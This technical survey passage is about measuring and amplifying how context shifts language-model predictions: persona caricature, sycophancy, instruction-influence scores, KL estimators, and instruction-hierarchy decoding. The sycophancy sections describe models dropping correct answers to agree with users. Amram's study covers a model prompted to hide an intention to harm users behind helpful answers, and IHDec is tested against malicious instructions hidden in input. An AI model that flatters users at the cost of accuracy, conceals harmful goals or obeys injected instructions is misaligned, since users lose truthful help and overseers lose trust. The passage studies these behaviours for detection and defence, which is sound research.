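Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of caricature for simulations in which a language model speaks for a kind of person. They start from a definition used for drawings, in which a caricature exaggerates its subject in a way that makes it easier to recognise, so a distortion that could be of anyone doesn't count.

The first step tests whether the persona is recognisable. The researchers generate 100 texts in which the persona discusses a topic and 100 in which "a person" discusses it. They train a simple classifier on most of these texts and test how well it tells the two kinds apart in the rest. If it does no better than chance, the simulation can't be a caricature.

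The second step measures exaggeration. The researchers collect two more kinds of text, one from the persona with no topic and one about the topic with no particular persona. They find the words that distinguish the two and use numerical representations of those words to define a line from topic to persona. Each simulated text then gets a score for how far it points along that line:

exaggeration = (simulation − default person) / (persona with no topic − default person)

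Each term is an average similarity to the persona end of the line. A score of 0 means the simulation reads like anyone discussing the topic, and a score of 1 means it reads like the persona talking with no set topic. In one example, GPT-4 simulates a nonbinary person posting about computers and electronics, but the posts are mostly about identity.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to online forum posts and interviews that GPT-4 generated for 15 personas. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and lowest for men and women. It was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones, probably because a broad topic gives the model less to write about besides the persona.

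The score doesn't cover every kind of stereotype. For example, GPT-4's simulated women wrote about vacuum cleaners and housework but scored low on exaggeration. The score also doesn't compare the simulation with real people, so we can't tell from it whether a persona's emphasis on identity is false or merely different from the default.

We expect amplification to raise this score. If the reference run has "a person" in place of the persona, words about the topic are likely in both runs, so they mostly cancel out of the shift and leave the words that mark the persona. But no published study seems to have applied *CoMPosT*, or a similar measure, to the same model's text at several amplification strengths.

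### Exaggerated and flattened personas

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compared simulated survey answers with those of real people. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four open models, using one survey of values and one of personality. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each country's simulated answers lay from the average of all countries, then divided this distance by the same figure for human respondents. A ratio of 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

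When the prompt gave only the respondent's country, the result was between 184% and 501%. Personas with many personal attributes gave 14% to 59%, so the same models could exaggerate national differences or nearly erase them, depending on the prompt. The design of the prompts may have contributed to both results. All 300 respondents with only a country label shared one prompt, and if their answers were too uniform, countries would look further apart even without any national stereotype. The attributes in the detailed personas were drawn without regard to country, which Chae and colleagues acknowledge may have caused some of the flattening.

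They also checked their measure by multiplying each country's difference from the average in the human data by 1.5, which raised the result to between 231% and 254%. The measure therefore grows roughly with the square of the difference, so 184% to 501% would correspond to differences about 1.4 to 2.2 times the real ones. This check is the closest to a test of caricature at several strengths, but it amplifies survey percentages, not a model's predictions.

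These results suggest that amplification would presumably worsen a simulation that already exaggerates national differences, but might improve one that flattens them if the reference run left out only the country. The effects may also spread when simulated people interact. In the simulated social networks of *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), the instructions inside each persona, and not just its demographic label, were the main cause of polarisation.

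Activation steering, which adds a direction to a network's internal activations instead of changing its predictions directly, has been tested at several strengths more often. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), personas were usually expressed most strongly at a moderate steering strength, while coherence kept falling as strength increased. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that steering most easily strengthened exaggerated and attention-grabbing styles. In one model, "hyperbolic" increased the most of 53 traits, while "respectful" did not increase, presumably because the model was already respectful. Amplifying predictions against a default assistant prompt might have the same bias, since it also favors departures from the model's usual manner.

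*DIAL* (2026) is closer to the method discussed here. It trains a small add-on to imitate classifier-free guidance at different strengths, so that users can choose how strongly a model follows an instruction such as "Be humorous" without running the model twice. Training stopped at the equivalent of α = 1 in the common formula because the guided text became less coherent beyond that. Scores for expressing a persona rose with the chosen strength, but a score for how humorous an answer is can't show when it is too humorous.

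### Children, villains and students

Caricature is less of a worry when the model starts by underplaying the role. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, had five open models play 211 characters and found that every model played immoral characters worse than moral ones. They narrowed this gap, without making the moral characters worse, by amplifying the parts of a profile that the models had suppressed. GPT-4o judged the performances on qualities such as consistency and fidelity to the character. Those scores could still miss caricature, because a character who is villainous in every line is consistent.

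Dong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model told to play a six-year-old states the melting point of iron as "1,538 degrees Celsius". They tested this tendency by asking models to write as people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25. They compared the text's reading level with the target level on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which converts word and sentence length into a school grade.

Amplification brought the writing closer to the target. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the average gap fell from 3.4 grades without amplification to 2.1 at α = 1 and 1.8 at α = 2. Dong and colleagues describe the reduction as nearly 50%, but that is true only of this model. The other four improved by 10% to 25%. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the gap was smallest at α = 1 and rose slightly at α = 2.

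If amplification had made every simulated child far too childish, these gaps would have grown, so the result counts against exaggeration, at least in the length of words and sentences. It is weaker evidence about manner, because the scale doesn't measure whether a real child or parent would talk that way. The giggling answer to the toddler, for example, might get a suitable grade. The gaps are also absolute differences, so they don't show whether the remaining errors came from text that was still too hard or had become too easy.

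Dong and colleagues also told the models to answer grade-school mathematics problems as a weak or a strong student. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Weak, α = 0 | Weak, α = 1 | Weak, α = 2 | Strong, α = 0 | Strong, α = 1 | Strong, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.0 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 91.0 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 75.5 |
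| Qwen-2.5-32B | 94.5 | 44.5 | 21.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 19.0 | 13.0 | 10.5 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

Without amplification, the Qwen models hardly played the weak student. At α = 1, Qwen-2.5-14B's weak student lost almost 60 points while its strong student lost only 2.5, so nearly all of the change came from the role. From α = 1 to α = 2, the weak student lost another 20.5 points, but the strong student also lost 14.5, so much of this second drop may reflect general damage to the model's mathematical ability rather than a more convincing weak student. For Llama, the same increase in α lowered only the strong student's score.

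It isn't clear that 11% is a realistic score for a weak student. Dong and colleagues treat a lower score as better, so by their measure a simulated student who got everything wrong would be perfect. They don't compare the simulated students with real ones. A real weak student would usually solve some of the easier problems and make recognisable mistakes on the others, such as adding where they should multiply. A model could reach the same 11% by giving random numbers. To tell an accurate imitation from a caricature, we would need to know which problems the simulated student got wrong and what mistakes it made.

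### Amplifying or subtracting a user's opinion

Whether amplification produces sycophancy depends on the direction in which the context shifts the model's predictions. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.80 when the user expresses no opinion. The table shows how that probability changes when the user suggests an answer, and when a decoder amplifies or subtracts the suggestion's effect.

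| Prediction | User suggests the wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With the opinion | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Opinion amplified, α = 1 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Opinion subtracted, α = 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

Amplification turns a small loss of confidence into a wrong answer. Subtraction protects the model from a mistaken user but also makes it resist a user who is right. The last row uses the common formula with the two runs swapped, so the run with the opinion becomes the reference. The swap goes further than ignoring the opinion, which would only return the probability to 0.80.

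No published study seems to have amplified a user's stated opinion and measured how often the model gave up a correct answer. The closest evidence is that amplifying false documents made models repeat the planted falsehoods much more often. The arithmetic is the same for a user's false claim. But if developers trained a chat model to correct its users, amplifying the claim could strengthen the correction instead, as happened at first with the comedy fan.

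There is more evidence that personal context makes models sycophantic when its effect isn't amplified. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that profiles built from a user's earlier conversations were associated with more agreement in several models. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, possibly because it was poor at building the profiles. User contexts didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either.

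*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that read the earlier conversation itself with models that used a memory system, which extracts and stores facts about the user. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems increased sycophancy, and much of the increase came from extraction. Extraction may act as crude amplification, since it removes the surrounding conversation and puts the user's views next to the new question.

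A profile could also make a model agree with the user more, whatever the profile says. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a check that compares answers to the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person. If the other person's profile increases agreement just as much, the user's particular views aren't the cause. The same control would suit a test of amplification, because a decoder that amplifies a whole profile would also amplify any general tendency to agree that comes with it.

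*OP-Bench* (2026) separates three types of agreement: going along with a user's false facts, confirming memories the system never stored, and deferring to a user's values. Only the first can be scored by checking an answer against the truth. A model that repeats a user's politics back may be flattering the user without making a factual error.

### Contrasting leading and neutral questions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy in Vision-Language Models*, use contrast to subtract a user's opinion. Their models answer questions about images, and a leading question adds a false hint, as in "Is there a dog in the image? It seems like there isn't." A language model first rewrites the question without the hint. The decoder then combines the two predictions:

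new logit = (1 + α) × neutral-question logit − α × leading-question logit

The method raises α when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two predictions is larger, on the assumption that a large difference means a strong bias. It also applies a plausibility mask that becomes stricter when the model is confident. A last step is supposed to reduce the influence of emotional questions, but as printed it multiplies every token's probability by the same number and then rescales the probabilities, which leaves them unchanged.

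The table gives accuracy in percent on the adversarial questions from POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in images.

| Model | Neutral question | Leading question | Leading question with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 82.2 | 49.0 | 85.6 |
| CogVLM2 | 86.8 | 57.0 | 87.6 |
| InternVL-1.5 | 78.8 | 59.0 | 78.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.6 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl2.1 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 79.9 |

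The method recovered essentially all of the lost accuracy on this test. It recovered less on RealworldQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. CogVLM2's accuracy fell from 63.7% on neutral questions to 9.2% on leading ones, and the method raised it to 47.7%.

Sycophancy caused only part of the damage from leading questions. We can work out how often each model said "yes" from its accuracy and F1 score, since half of the objects are present. When the hint falsely claimed that an absent object was there, Qwen-VL said "yes" to 8% of the questions, compared with 20% without a hint. A sycophantic model would have said "yes" more often. Whatever the user suggested, Qwen-VL answered "no" to almost everything and mPLUG-Owl2.1 answered "yes" to almost everything. The other three models moved towards the user's hint in both directions.

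Most of the recovery also seems to come from rewriting the question rather than from the contrast. On adversarial questions, Qwen-VL's F1 score was 10.6 with the hint, 77.4 with rewriting alone and 84.3 with the full method. Rewriting therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the gain. Qwen-VL scored 82.6 on the original neutral questions, so the contrast may mainly have made up for imperfect rewriting.

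The mask may also be a cause. Zhao and colleagues sampled the ordinary answers, and earlier work on object hallucination showed that a mask alone can make sampled answers more accurate. On MME, a broad test of image understanding, the full method raised accuracy on neutral questions from 63% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues intend rewriting to leave neutral questions unchanged. If it does, there is no difference to amplify, and only the mask could change the answer.

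Every hint in the main tests was wrong, which favours any method that moves away from the hint. Zhao and colleagues therefore also tried correct hints, and accuracy mostly didn't fall, though there were some small losses. This is better than the worked example suggests, perhaps because a correct hint usually leaves a confident model's prediction almost unchanged. Hints from a user who knows something the model doesn't would be a harder test, because they should change the answer.

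### Can a decoder separate flattery from fair agreement?

The shift that a user's opinion causes in a model's predictions contains every effect of that opinion, including the effect of any good reason to accept it. Research on activations suggests that models represent some of these effects separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering three models towards sycophantic agreement increased it without affecting genuine agreement or flattering praise, and stronger steering increased it more. This shows that amplification can cause sycophancy when the amplified direction is specific to sycophancy, but the shift from a user's profile or opinion is much less specific.

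A model can be sycophantic even when the user states no opinion. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the same parts of a network carried a user's preferred answer however the user phrased it. When the user asked "Are you sure?", which doesn't favour any particular answer, different parts suppressed the model's first answer and promoted another. A contrast tuned on stated opinions may therefore fail when a user only expresses doubt.

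Steering away from sycophancy has had mixed results. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that steering two models towards critical roles lowered sycophancy up to the chosen steering strength, but the effect wasn't consistent across the whole range of strengths. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how often a model challenged users who needed it. Steering against sycophancy raised this rate only from 16% to 20%. Steering towards constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of unwarranted challenges from 1% to 5%.

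## How can the shift show how much an instruction influenced one answer?

To measure an instruction's influence on a finished text, the software runs the text through the model twice, with and without the instruction, and draws no new tokens. The text's score is the difference between its two log-probabilities:

score(text) = log p(text given the instruction) − log p(text without it)

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the score is the sum of the tokens' shifts. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits, and each bit means the instruction doubled the text's probability. In the four-token example, "Wow" scores about 3.3 bits, "Oh" 1.7 and "The" −0.6.

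The token shifts also show where in the text the instruction had its effect. In the film-review example, "Really superb" has a probability of 0.25 without the instruction and 0.45 with it, for a score of 0.85 bits. The whole score comes from "superb", because "Really" is equally likely in both runs.

### The score as evidence

By Bayes' rule, a text that scores S bits multiplies the odds that the instruction was present by 2^S. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to include the instruction to be enthusiastic. If the answer opens with "Wow", the odds rise from even to about ten to one, a probability of 91%. If it opens with "The", the probability falls to 40%. These results also depend on how likely the instruction was to begin with. If only one conversation in a hundred includes it, "Wow" raises the probability from 1% to just 9%.

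*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested this reading on texts of known origin. The chat version of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, continued sequences of numbers under a system prompt about loving either owls or trains. Amram then had the base model, which has only been pre-trained, score each sequence after descriptions of an owl-loving assistant and a train-loving one, separately. A random owl sequence scored higher for owls than a random train sequence 62% of the time, where 50% is chance. Adding together the scores of 30 sequences raised this to 96%.

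In another test, the system prompt gave the model a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully. Amram removed any answers that looked suspicious and compared the rest with answers written without the prompt. With 30 answers, the base model's scores ranked the two sources correctly 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when asked which prompt had produced the answers.

With a single answer, the base model reached 62% on this test, but the chat model that wrote the answers reached 97% when it scored them with the real system prompts. One answer can therefore be strong evidence with the right model and the exact prompt. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test separates two known sources better than the ratio of the probabilities they give the text. The lemma doesn't cover approximations of those sources, and Amram found that the base model's scores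 overstated the evidence. A score of 3.3 bits from such a model doesn't justify odds of ten to one until someone has checked the model's scores against texts of known origin.

### When reasoning comes before the answer

Reasoning models set a trap for this measurement. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells a model to recommend the shop's own laptop. The model's chain of thought settles on that laptop 90% of the time with the instruction and 10% of the time without it. Once the reasoning has settled on it, the model names that laptop 99% of the time in either run. If we score only the final answer, leaving the reasoning in both runs, we get zero bits, although the instruction usually decided the outcome. The reasoning carries the whole effect, about 3.2 bits:

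score(reasoning and answer) = score(reasoning) + score(answer given the reasoning)

Deleting the reasoning from both runs doesn't help, because the model never answers without reasoning first. The right probability for the answer alone is an average over every chain of thought that could have come before it. If the model names the shop's laptop 1% of the time after settling on another one, this average is 0.89 with the instruction and 0.11 without it, which gives a score of about 3 bits. For a real model, we could only estimate the average by sampling many chains of thought.

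Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, avoid this problem by scoring the reasoning and the answer together. They delete one word of the prompt at a time and measure how much the average log-probability of the whole response changes.

Scoring the reasoning and the answer together can also mislead. A chain of thought that quotes the system prompt will score very highly, even if the model then breaks the quoted rule, because the model would hardly ever produce the quotation without the prompt. Separate scores for the reasoning and the answer wouldn't reveal the violation either, so someone still has to read the text.

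### Ranking the vocabulary

We can also rank every token in the vocabulary by its shift at one position, instead of scoring a finished text. Sanchez and colleagues did this for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", with no prompt in the reference run. As the model continued the story, tokens such as "dragons", "wings" and "Cathedral" appeared near the top of the rankings, and "Queensland", "1913" and "hostages" near the bottom. The researchers suggest comparing a new prompt with the current one the same way to see what an edit changes.

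Some of the rankings look odd. After "Eiff" in the story, the obvious next token was "el", but the top three were "Armory", "Library" and "restrooms". As with the ending of "unicorn" in contrastive decoding, both runs presumably gave "el" a probability close to 1, so its shift was close to zero. Weighting each shift by the token's with-context probability, as the KL divergence does, would fix this. In the four-token example, the weighting moves the junk token from first place to third and puts "Oh" first.

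### Inferring the strength behind a text

Context Steering generates text at a chosen strength λ, but it can also run in reverse to estimate which λ would have made an existing text most likely. He et al. calculate the text's probability at a range of strengths and rescale the results to sum to one, which gives a probability for each λ.

The best λ has a simple relation to the score. As λ rises, the text's log-probability changes at this rate:

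rate of change = sum over tokens of (the token's shift − the average shift at strength λ)

The average uses the amplified probabilities. The rate reaches zero when the text's score equals the total of these averages, so the inferred λ is the strength at which the text's score would be typical. In the four-token example, "Oh" is most likely at a strength of about 0.75 and "Wow" at about 1.56. "The" keeps getting more likely as the strength falls, so its inferred λ is the lowest one allowed.

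When the context is a remark about the user's proficiency in STEM, He and colleagues put the opposite remark in the reference run so that the topic alone doesn't raise the inferred λ. This works only if the text resembles what the model would write for at least one of the two remarks. When they scored explanations written for a toddler, the method placed the toddler further from "beginner" than it placed the other users, because the playful language was unlike the text for either a beginner or someone familiar with the subject.

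They also tested the method on tweets that express hatred indirectly, through irony or puns. The task was to pick the message a tweet implied, for example that immigrants are invaders or that immigrants should be deported. The method used each candidate message as the context and chose the one that made the tweet most likely. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Target of the tweets | Candidate messages | Context Steering | Direct prompting | People |
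|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 2 | 82 | 50 | 88 |
| Immigrants | 3 | 47 | 37 | 64 |
| Muslims | 2 | 60.5 | 62 | 63 |

With 50 to 70 tweets per group, the margin of error is about 12 to 14 points, so only the first result shows a clear improvement over direct prompting. People did little better than either method on the tweets about Muslims, which suggests that the correct labels were debatable.

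The paper's formula for probabilities misprints the exponent 1 + λ as λ, which matters here because the test used λ = −0.5. With the correct exponent, a message gets a higher score if it makes the tweet more likely. The printed exponent would be negative and would give the highest score to the message that fits the tweet worst, so an accuracy of 82% makes sense only with the correct one. Anyone who inferred λ from the printed formula would also get values that are one too high.

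In He and colleagues' last test, three people rated how strongly each tweet promoted a stereotype. The inferred λ matched their ratings better than GPT-3.5's ratings did (p = 0.0295). This result is encouraging but tentative, since there were only three raters.

### Choosing examples and tokens for training

An instruction can also have little influence on the answer that a training set pairs with it. A factual sentence might be a good response to both "answer the question" and "summarise the passage", so a model can learn to produce it without learning much about following instructions. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, look for examples whose output really depends on the instruction. For each example, a model writes four other instructions that would suit the same input, without seeing the output. The score is then:

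score = log p(output given the true instruction) − log(average p(output given each alternative))

The average approximates the output's probability when the instruction is unknown, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. If any of the four alternatives makes the output as likely as the true instruction does, the average is at least a quarter of the output's probability under the true instruction, so the score is at most 2 bits.

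Kadasi and colleagues trained three small models on three datasets, keeping 5% of each dataset. Choosing examples with some version of the score gave the best result in eight of the nine combinations, and random choice did best in the other. The average gain over random choice was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark percentages, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. That average uses the best of several versions of the score for each combination, which makes the score look better. When they kept 15% of the data, a version of the score did best in five of the nine.

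Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with individual tokens, because the usual methods reward an answer as a whole and a comma gets as much credit as the key step in a calculation. Li and colleagues instead weight tokens by how much a contrary prompt changes the prediction. They use each token's rank within its answer as the weight, because the first token often has a very large KL divergence and would otherwise get much of the credit.

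Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, scored higher when trained with unequal credit than with equal credit. Its accuracy rose from 35.9% to 39.3% on MMMU-Pro, a broad test of visual reasoning, and from 82.1% to 83.1% on MM12K, a set of mathematics questions. Using the shift of the token written, instead of the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, gave 82.9% on MM12K.

### Reference, length and wording

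If the reference run is poor, using the score can be worse than not using it. Li and colleagues repeated the training with several references, and the table shows the resulting accuracy on MM12K.

| Reference run | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (equal credit for every token) | 82.1 |
| No prompt | 76.9 |
| Question without the image | 81.4 |
| "Answer the question" | 82.3 |
| Question plus an instruction to answer wrongly | 83.1 |

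The differences among the last three references are small, but comparing with no prompt scored five points lower than leaving the tokens unweighted. Removing the whole prompt probably highlights most tokens, because most depend on there being some question to answer.

Amram found a related problem when comparing against a neutral description of an assistant. A description of an assistant with an unspecified hidden intention separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones just as well as the specific description did. But it also perfectly separated the owl-loving answers from ordinary ones, though the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. The score mostly reflected whether the model had been following some unusual prompt. To attribute an answer to a particular instruction, we need to compare that instruction with other plausible ones, as the Task-Specificity Score does. The result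 still depends on which alternatives we choose, and far-fetched ones will inflate it.

The score is a sum over tokens, so it depends on the answer's length. Jiang and colleagues count a prompt word as influential if deleting it changes the average log-probability by at least 0.1 nats per token. Over a 300-token response, that adds up to 30 nats, or 43 bits. Dividing by the length makes long and short answers comparable, but it can also hide a large effect on a single word. If "Wow" is the only token that an instruction affects in a 100-token answer, its 3.3 bits become 0.03 bits per token. The total is the right quantity for judging whether the instruction was present, while the average is better for comparing how strongly two texts reflect it.

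The score also responds to wording that has little to do with meaning. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, deleting the word "and" from earlier in the text lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, making it less likely than "significant", at 12.1%. They then had four models classify prompt words whose deletion had substantially changed the probability of the whole response. Depending on the model and the test, between 9% and 68% of these words were labeled irrelevant to the response. In a similar test on single predictions, people mostly agreed with one of the models, rating 87% of 150 such words superfluous. Some of the effect may come from the deletion itself, since removing a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical.

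*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) similarly found that, in all but two small models, the template around a question explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. Raw logits probably exaggerate the template's influence, because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the probabilities.

Rewording doesn't always matter so much. When Amram described the owl and train lovers in three other ways, the base model's success with single texts changed by at most 7 percentage points. But the chat model that had written the texts lost 9 to 28 points when it scored them with reworded system prompts. The text being scored can also reveal a prompt through style alone. Olmo's owl-loving answers used "I" 56% of the time, compared with 4% for ordinary answers, so a high score for loving owls may be largely due to the first person.

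### Does a high score show that the instruction caused the text?

The score depends only on the text, the two contexts and the model that does the scoring. Opening an email with "Wow" scores 3.3 bits whether the writer was a person or a model following the instruction, so a high score alone can't establish that anyone gave the instruction.

If we know that the model had the instruction, and we score the text with the same model and settings, we can calculate the minimum share of answers with a given opening word that would have opened differently without the instruction. The model opens with "Wow" in 9.9% of runs with the instruction and 1% without it. Even if every run in that 1% would also have produced "Wow" with the instruction, they would account for only about a tenth of the instructed cases. So at least about 90% of the answers that opened with "Wow" would have opened differently without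 the instruction. In general, for a positive score of S bits, this share is at least 1 − 2^(−S), which gives 70% for "Oh". The formula gives no minimum for "The", because the instruction made it less likely.

An instruction that influences the answer can still score low if another part of the context has the same effect. If the system prompt asks for French and the user also writes in French, deleting the system prompt may change almost nothing, even though it would have been enough to produce French if the user had written in another language. We would have to remove both to measure their joint effect.

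For long answers, the guarantee is nearly always met and is not very informative. Suppose a model would name Paris as the capital of France whatever its instructions, and the system prompt asks for a formal tone. A formal paragraph about Paris might score 40 bits, so without the instruction the model would almost certainly have written a different paragraph, but it would still have named Paris. The score applies to one exact string of tokens, while a reader usually wants to know whether the instruction changed the claim. To find out, we would have to generate answers with and without the instruction and compare how often the claim appears, in any wording.

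## How can the shift measure an instruction's influence on a model in general?

A single answer can score high or low by luck. To measure an instruction's influence more generally, we average the score over all the answers the model might give with the instruction. That average is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

KL = sum over texts of p(text with the instruction) × log(p(text with the instruction) / p(text without it))

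In the four-token example, the earlier figure of 0.35 converts to about 0.50 bits, so each opening word gives, on average, half a bit of evidence that the instruction was there.

This figure applies to one question. An instruction to refuse off-topic requests, for example, may have almost no effect when the user stays on topic. To get a figure for the model in general, we also have to average over questions, and the result depends on which questions we choose.

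### Estimating the average over long answers

There are too many possible long answers to sum over, so the plain estimator samples answers from the model given the instruction and averages their scores. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the four-token example, 60% of draws are "The", whose score is negative, so a single draw usually gives a negative estimate of a quantity that can't be negative. The standard deviation is 1.4 bits for one draw and still 0.14 bits for the average of a hundred.

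*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) keeps the sampled text but replaces each token's shift with the exact KL divergence at that position. This adds little work because the software has already computed both full predictions at each position. The only randomness left is in which text the model wrote, and the estimate is never negative.

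In the film-review example, the plain estimator gives 0 bits for either answer that begins with "Quite", 0.85 for "Really superb" and −2.32 for "Really good". The improved one gives 0 after "Quite" and 0.53 after "Really", whichever word comes next. Both estimators average 0.27 bits, but the standard deviation falls from 0.72 to 0.27.

Amini and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The arithmetic is the same for two models as for two contexts. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation of the estimate fell from 0.16 to 0.11 around an average of 6.76, about the same improvement as doubling the number of samples. A popular alternative, designed to avoid negative estimates, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54.

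### Almost any edit has some influence

Like the score of a single answer, a positive KL divergence may reflect an instruction's wording instead of its meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time.

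They therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical models this way, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect of gender or writing style. The method can still detect real effects, since it showed clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence were much more sensitive than counting changed answers. For a system prompt, a comparable control would be an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

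### Persuasive contexts and susceptible questions

Some contexts change a model's answers more than others, and some questions are easier to influence. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, define a score for each:

- A context's persuasion score is the KL divergence between the model's answers with that context and its answers averaged over all the contexts under consideration.
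- A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of those contexts. It equals the mutual information between context and answer, meaning how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer.

The reference here is the average over contexts that Bayes' rule calls for, which other methods approximate by deleting the context.

The researchers tested six Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 topics such as capitals and official languages. For each topic they used 50 real names, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. For open questions, contexts that mentioned the name in the question were more persuasive than those that didn't on at least 95% of topics. For yes-or-no questions, the same was true on at least 83% of topics. Adding "Definitely" to a claim tended to make it more persuasive for yes-or-no questions but not for open ones.

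With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, questions about real names were significantly less susceptible than questions about invented names on 73 topics when the questions were open and on 61 when they were yes-or-no. Names that often appeared alongside their answers in the training data tended to be less susceptible, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

The score measures how far the probabilities move in any direction, so a context can count as persuasive without persuading the model to agree. Du and colleagues checked whether contexts whose answer the model adopted had higher scores than contexts that left its original answer in place. This was true on 59% of topics for open questions, but only 34% for yes-or-no questions. The score also covers only the first token of the answer, so it could miss a change from "New York" to "New Delhi".

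### Comparing the influence of system prompts and users

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a special case of susceptibility. Suppose we toss a coin to decide whether to include an instruction, then draw one token. The divergence is the average number of bits of information the token gives about the coin toss, so it can't exceed one bit. This limit makes results easier to compare across instructions, but it hides differences among strong ones. If an instruction makes a token nearly certain, the KL divergence is about 10 bits when the token's original probability was one in a thousand and 20 bits when it was one in a million. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is close to one bit in both cases.

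Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, use it to compare the parts of a conversation. They want the system prompt to take precedence over the user, the user over the model's earlier replies, and those replies over outside data such as search results. Their decoder does the following at each token:

1. It runs the model on the whole conversation, then again with each role's text removed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full run and each reduced one is that role's influence.
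2. If a lower-ranking role has more influence than a higher-ranking one, it treats the two as in conflict.
3. It subtracts the log-probabilities without the higher role's text from those without the conflicting text.
4. It rescales this difference to a fixed overall size and adds it to the ordinary logits. The addition shrinks by 3% with each token, so after 100 tokens only about 5% of it is left.

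If the user's message conflicts with the system prompt, step 3 compares a run that has only the system prompt with one that has only the user's message. The first run lacks the user's question as well as the conflicting demand, which may be why answers drifted off topic when Liu and colleagues left out the gradual reduction.

The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranking instructions, in percent. VerIH is a version of Qwen3-8B that other researchers trained to respect this ranking.

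| Model and method | No conflict | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 66.0 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IHDec | 71.0 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 73.1 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, IHDec | 76.7 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 85.2 | 27.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, IHDec | 80.4 | 43.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, VerIH | 85.4 | 47.6 | 51.7 |

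IHDec helped all three models when instructions conflicted, but VerIH scored higher in every column. For Qwen3-8B, a prompt that explained the ranking also beat IHDec in one-turn conflicts, scoring 48.9%, though it barely helped in longer conversations. On a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in the input, IHDec raised Llama's average from 29.2% to 53.8%. When the added instructions were compatible with the task, IHDec lowered the average from 62.3% to 54.3%, which the paper calls a marginal decrease.

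Measuring influence seems to be useful in longer conversations. With Llama, constant steering did much worse than measurement-based steering in multi-turn conflicts (34.1%, compared with 50.7%), though it did slightly better in one-turn conflicts (56.4%). However, the measurement is a poor detector of conflict, since it triggered steering in 56% of one-turn and 78% of multi-turn cases where the instructions were compatible.

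This is partly due to the comparison in step 2. Removing the user's message usually removes the topic, which affects most of the answer, while removing a rule about capital letters may affect much less. The user's text can therefore have more influence even when the model obeys the system prompt. In multi-turn conversations, Liu and colleagues found that among answers that followed the rules, the user's average influence on the first token was at least as large as the system prompt's. Moving the system prompt to the end of the input didn't change the overall pattern, so its distance from the answer doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers describe their measure as a proxy for influence and don't claim that it identifies causes.

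### Finding the sentence responsible

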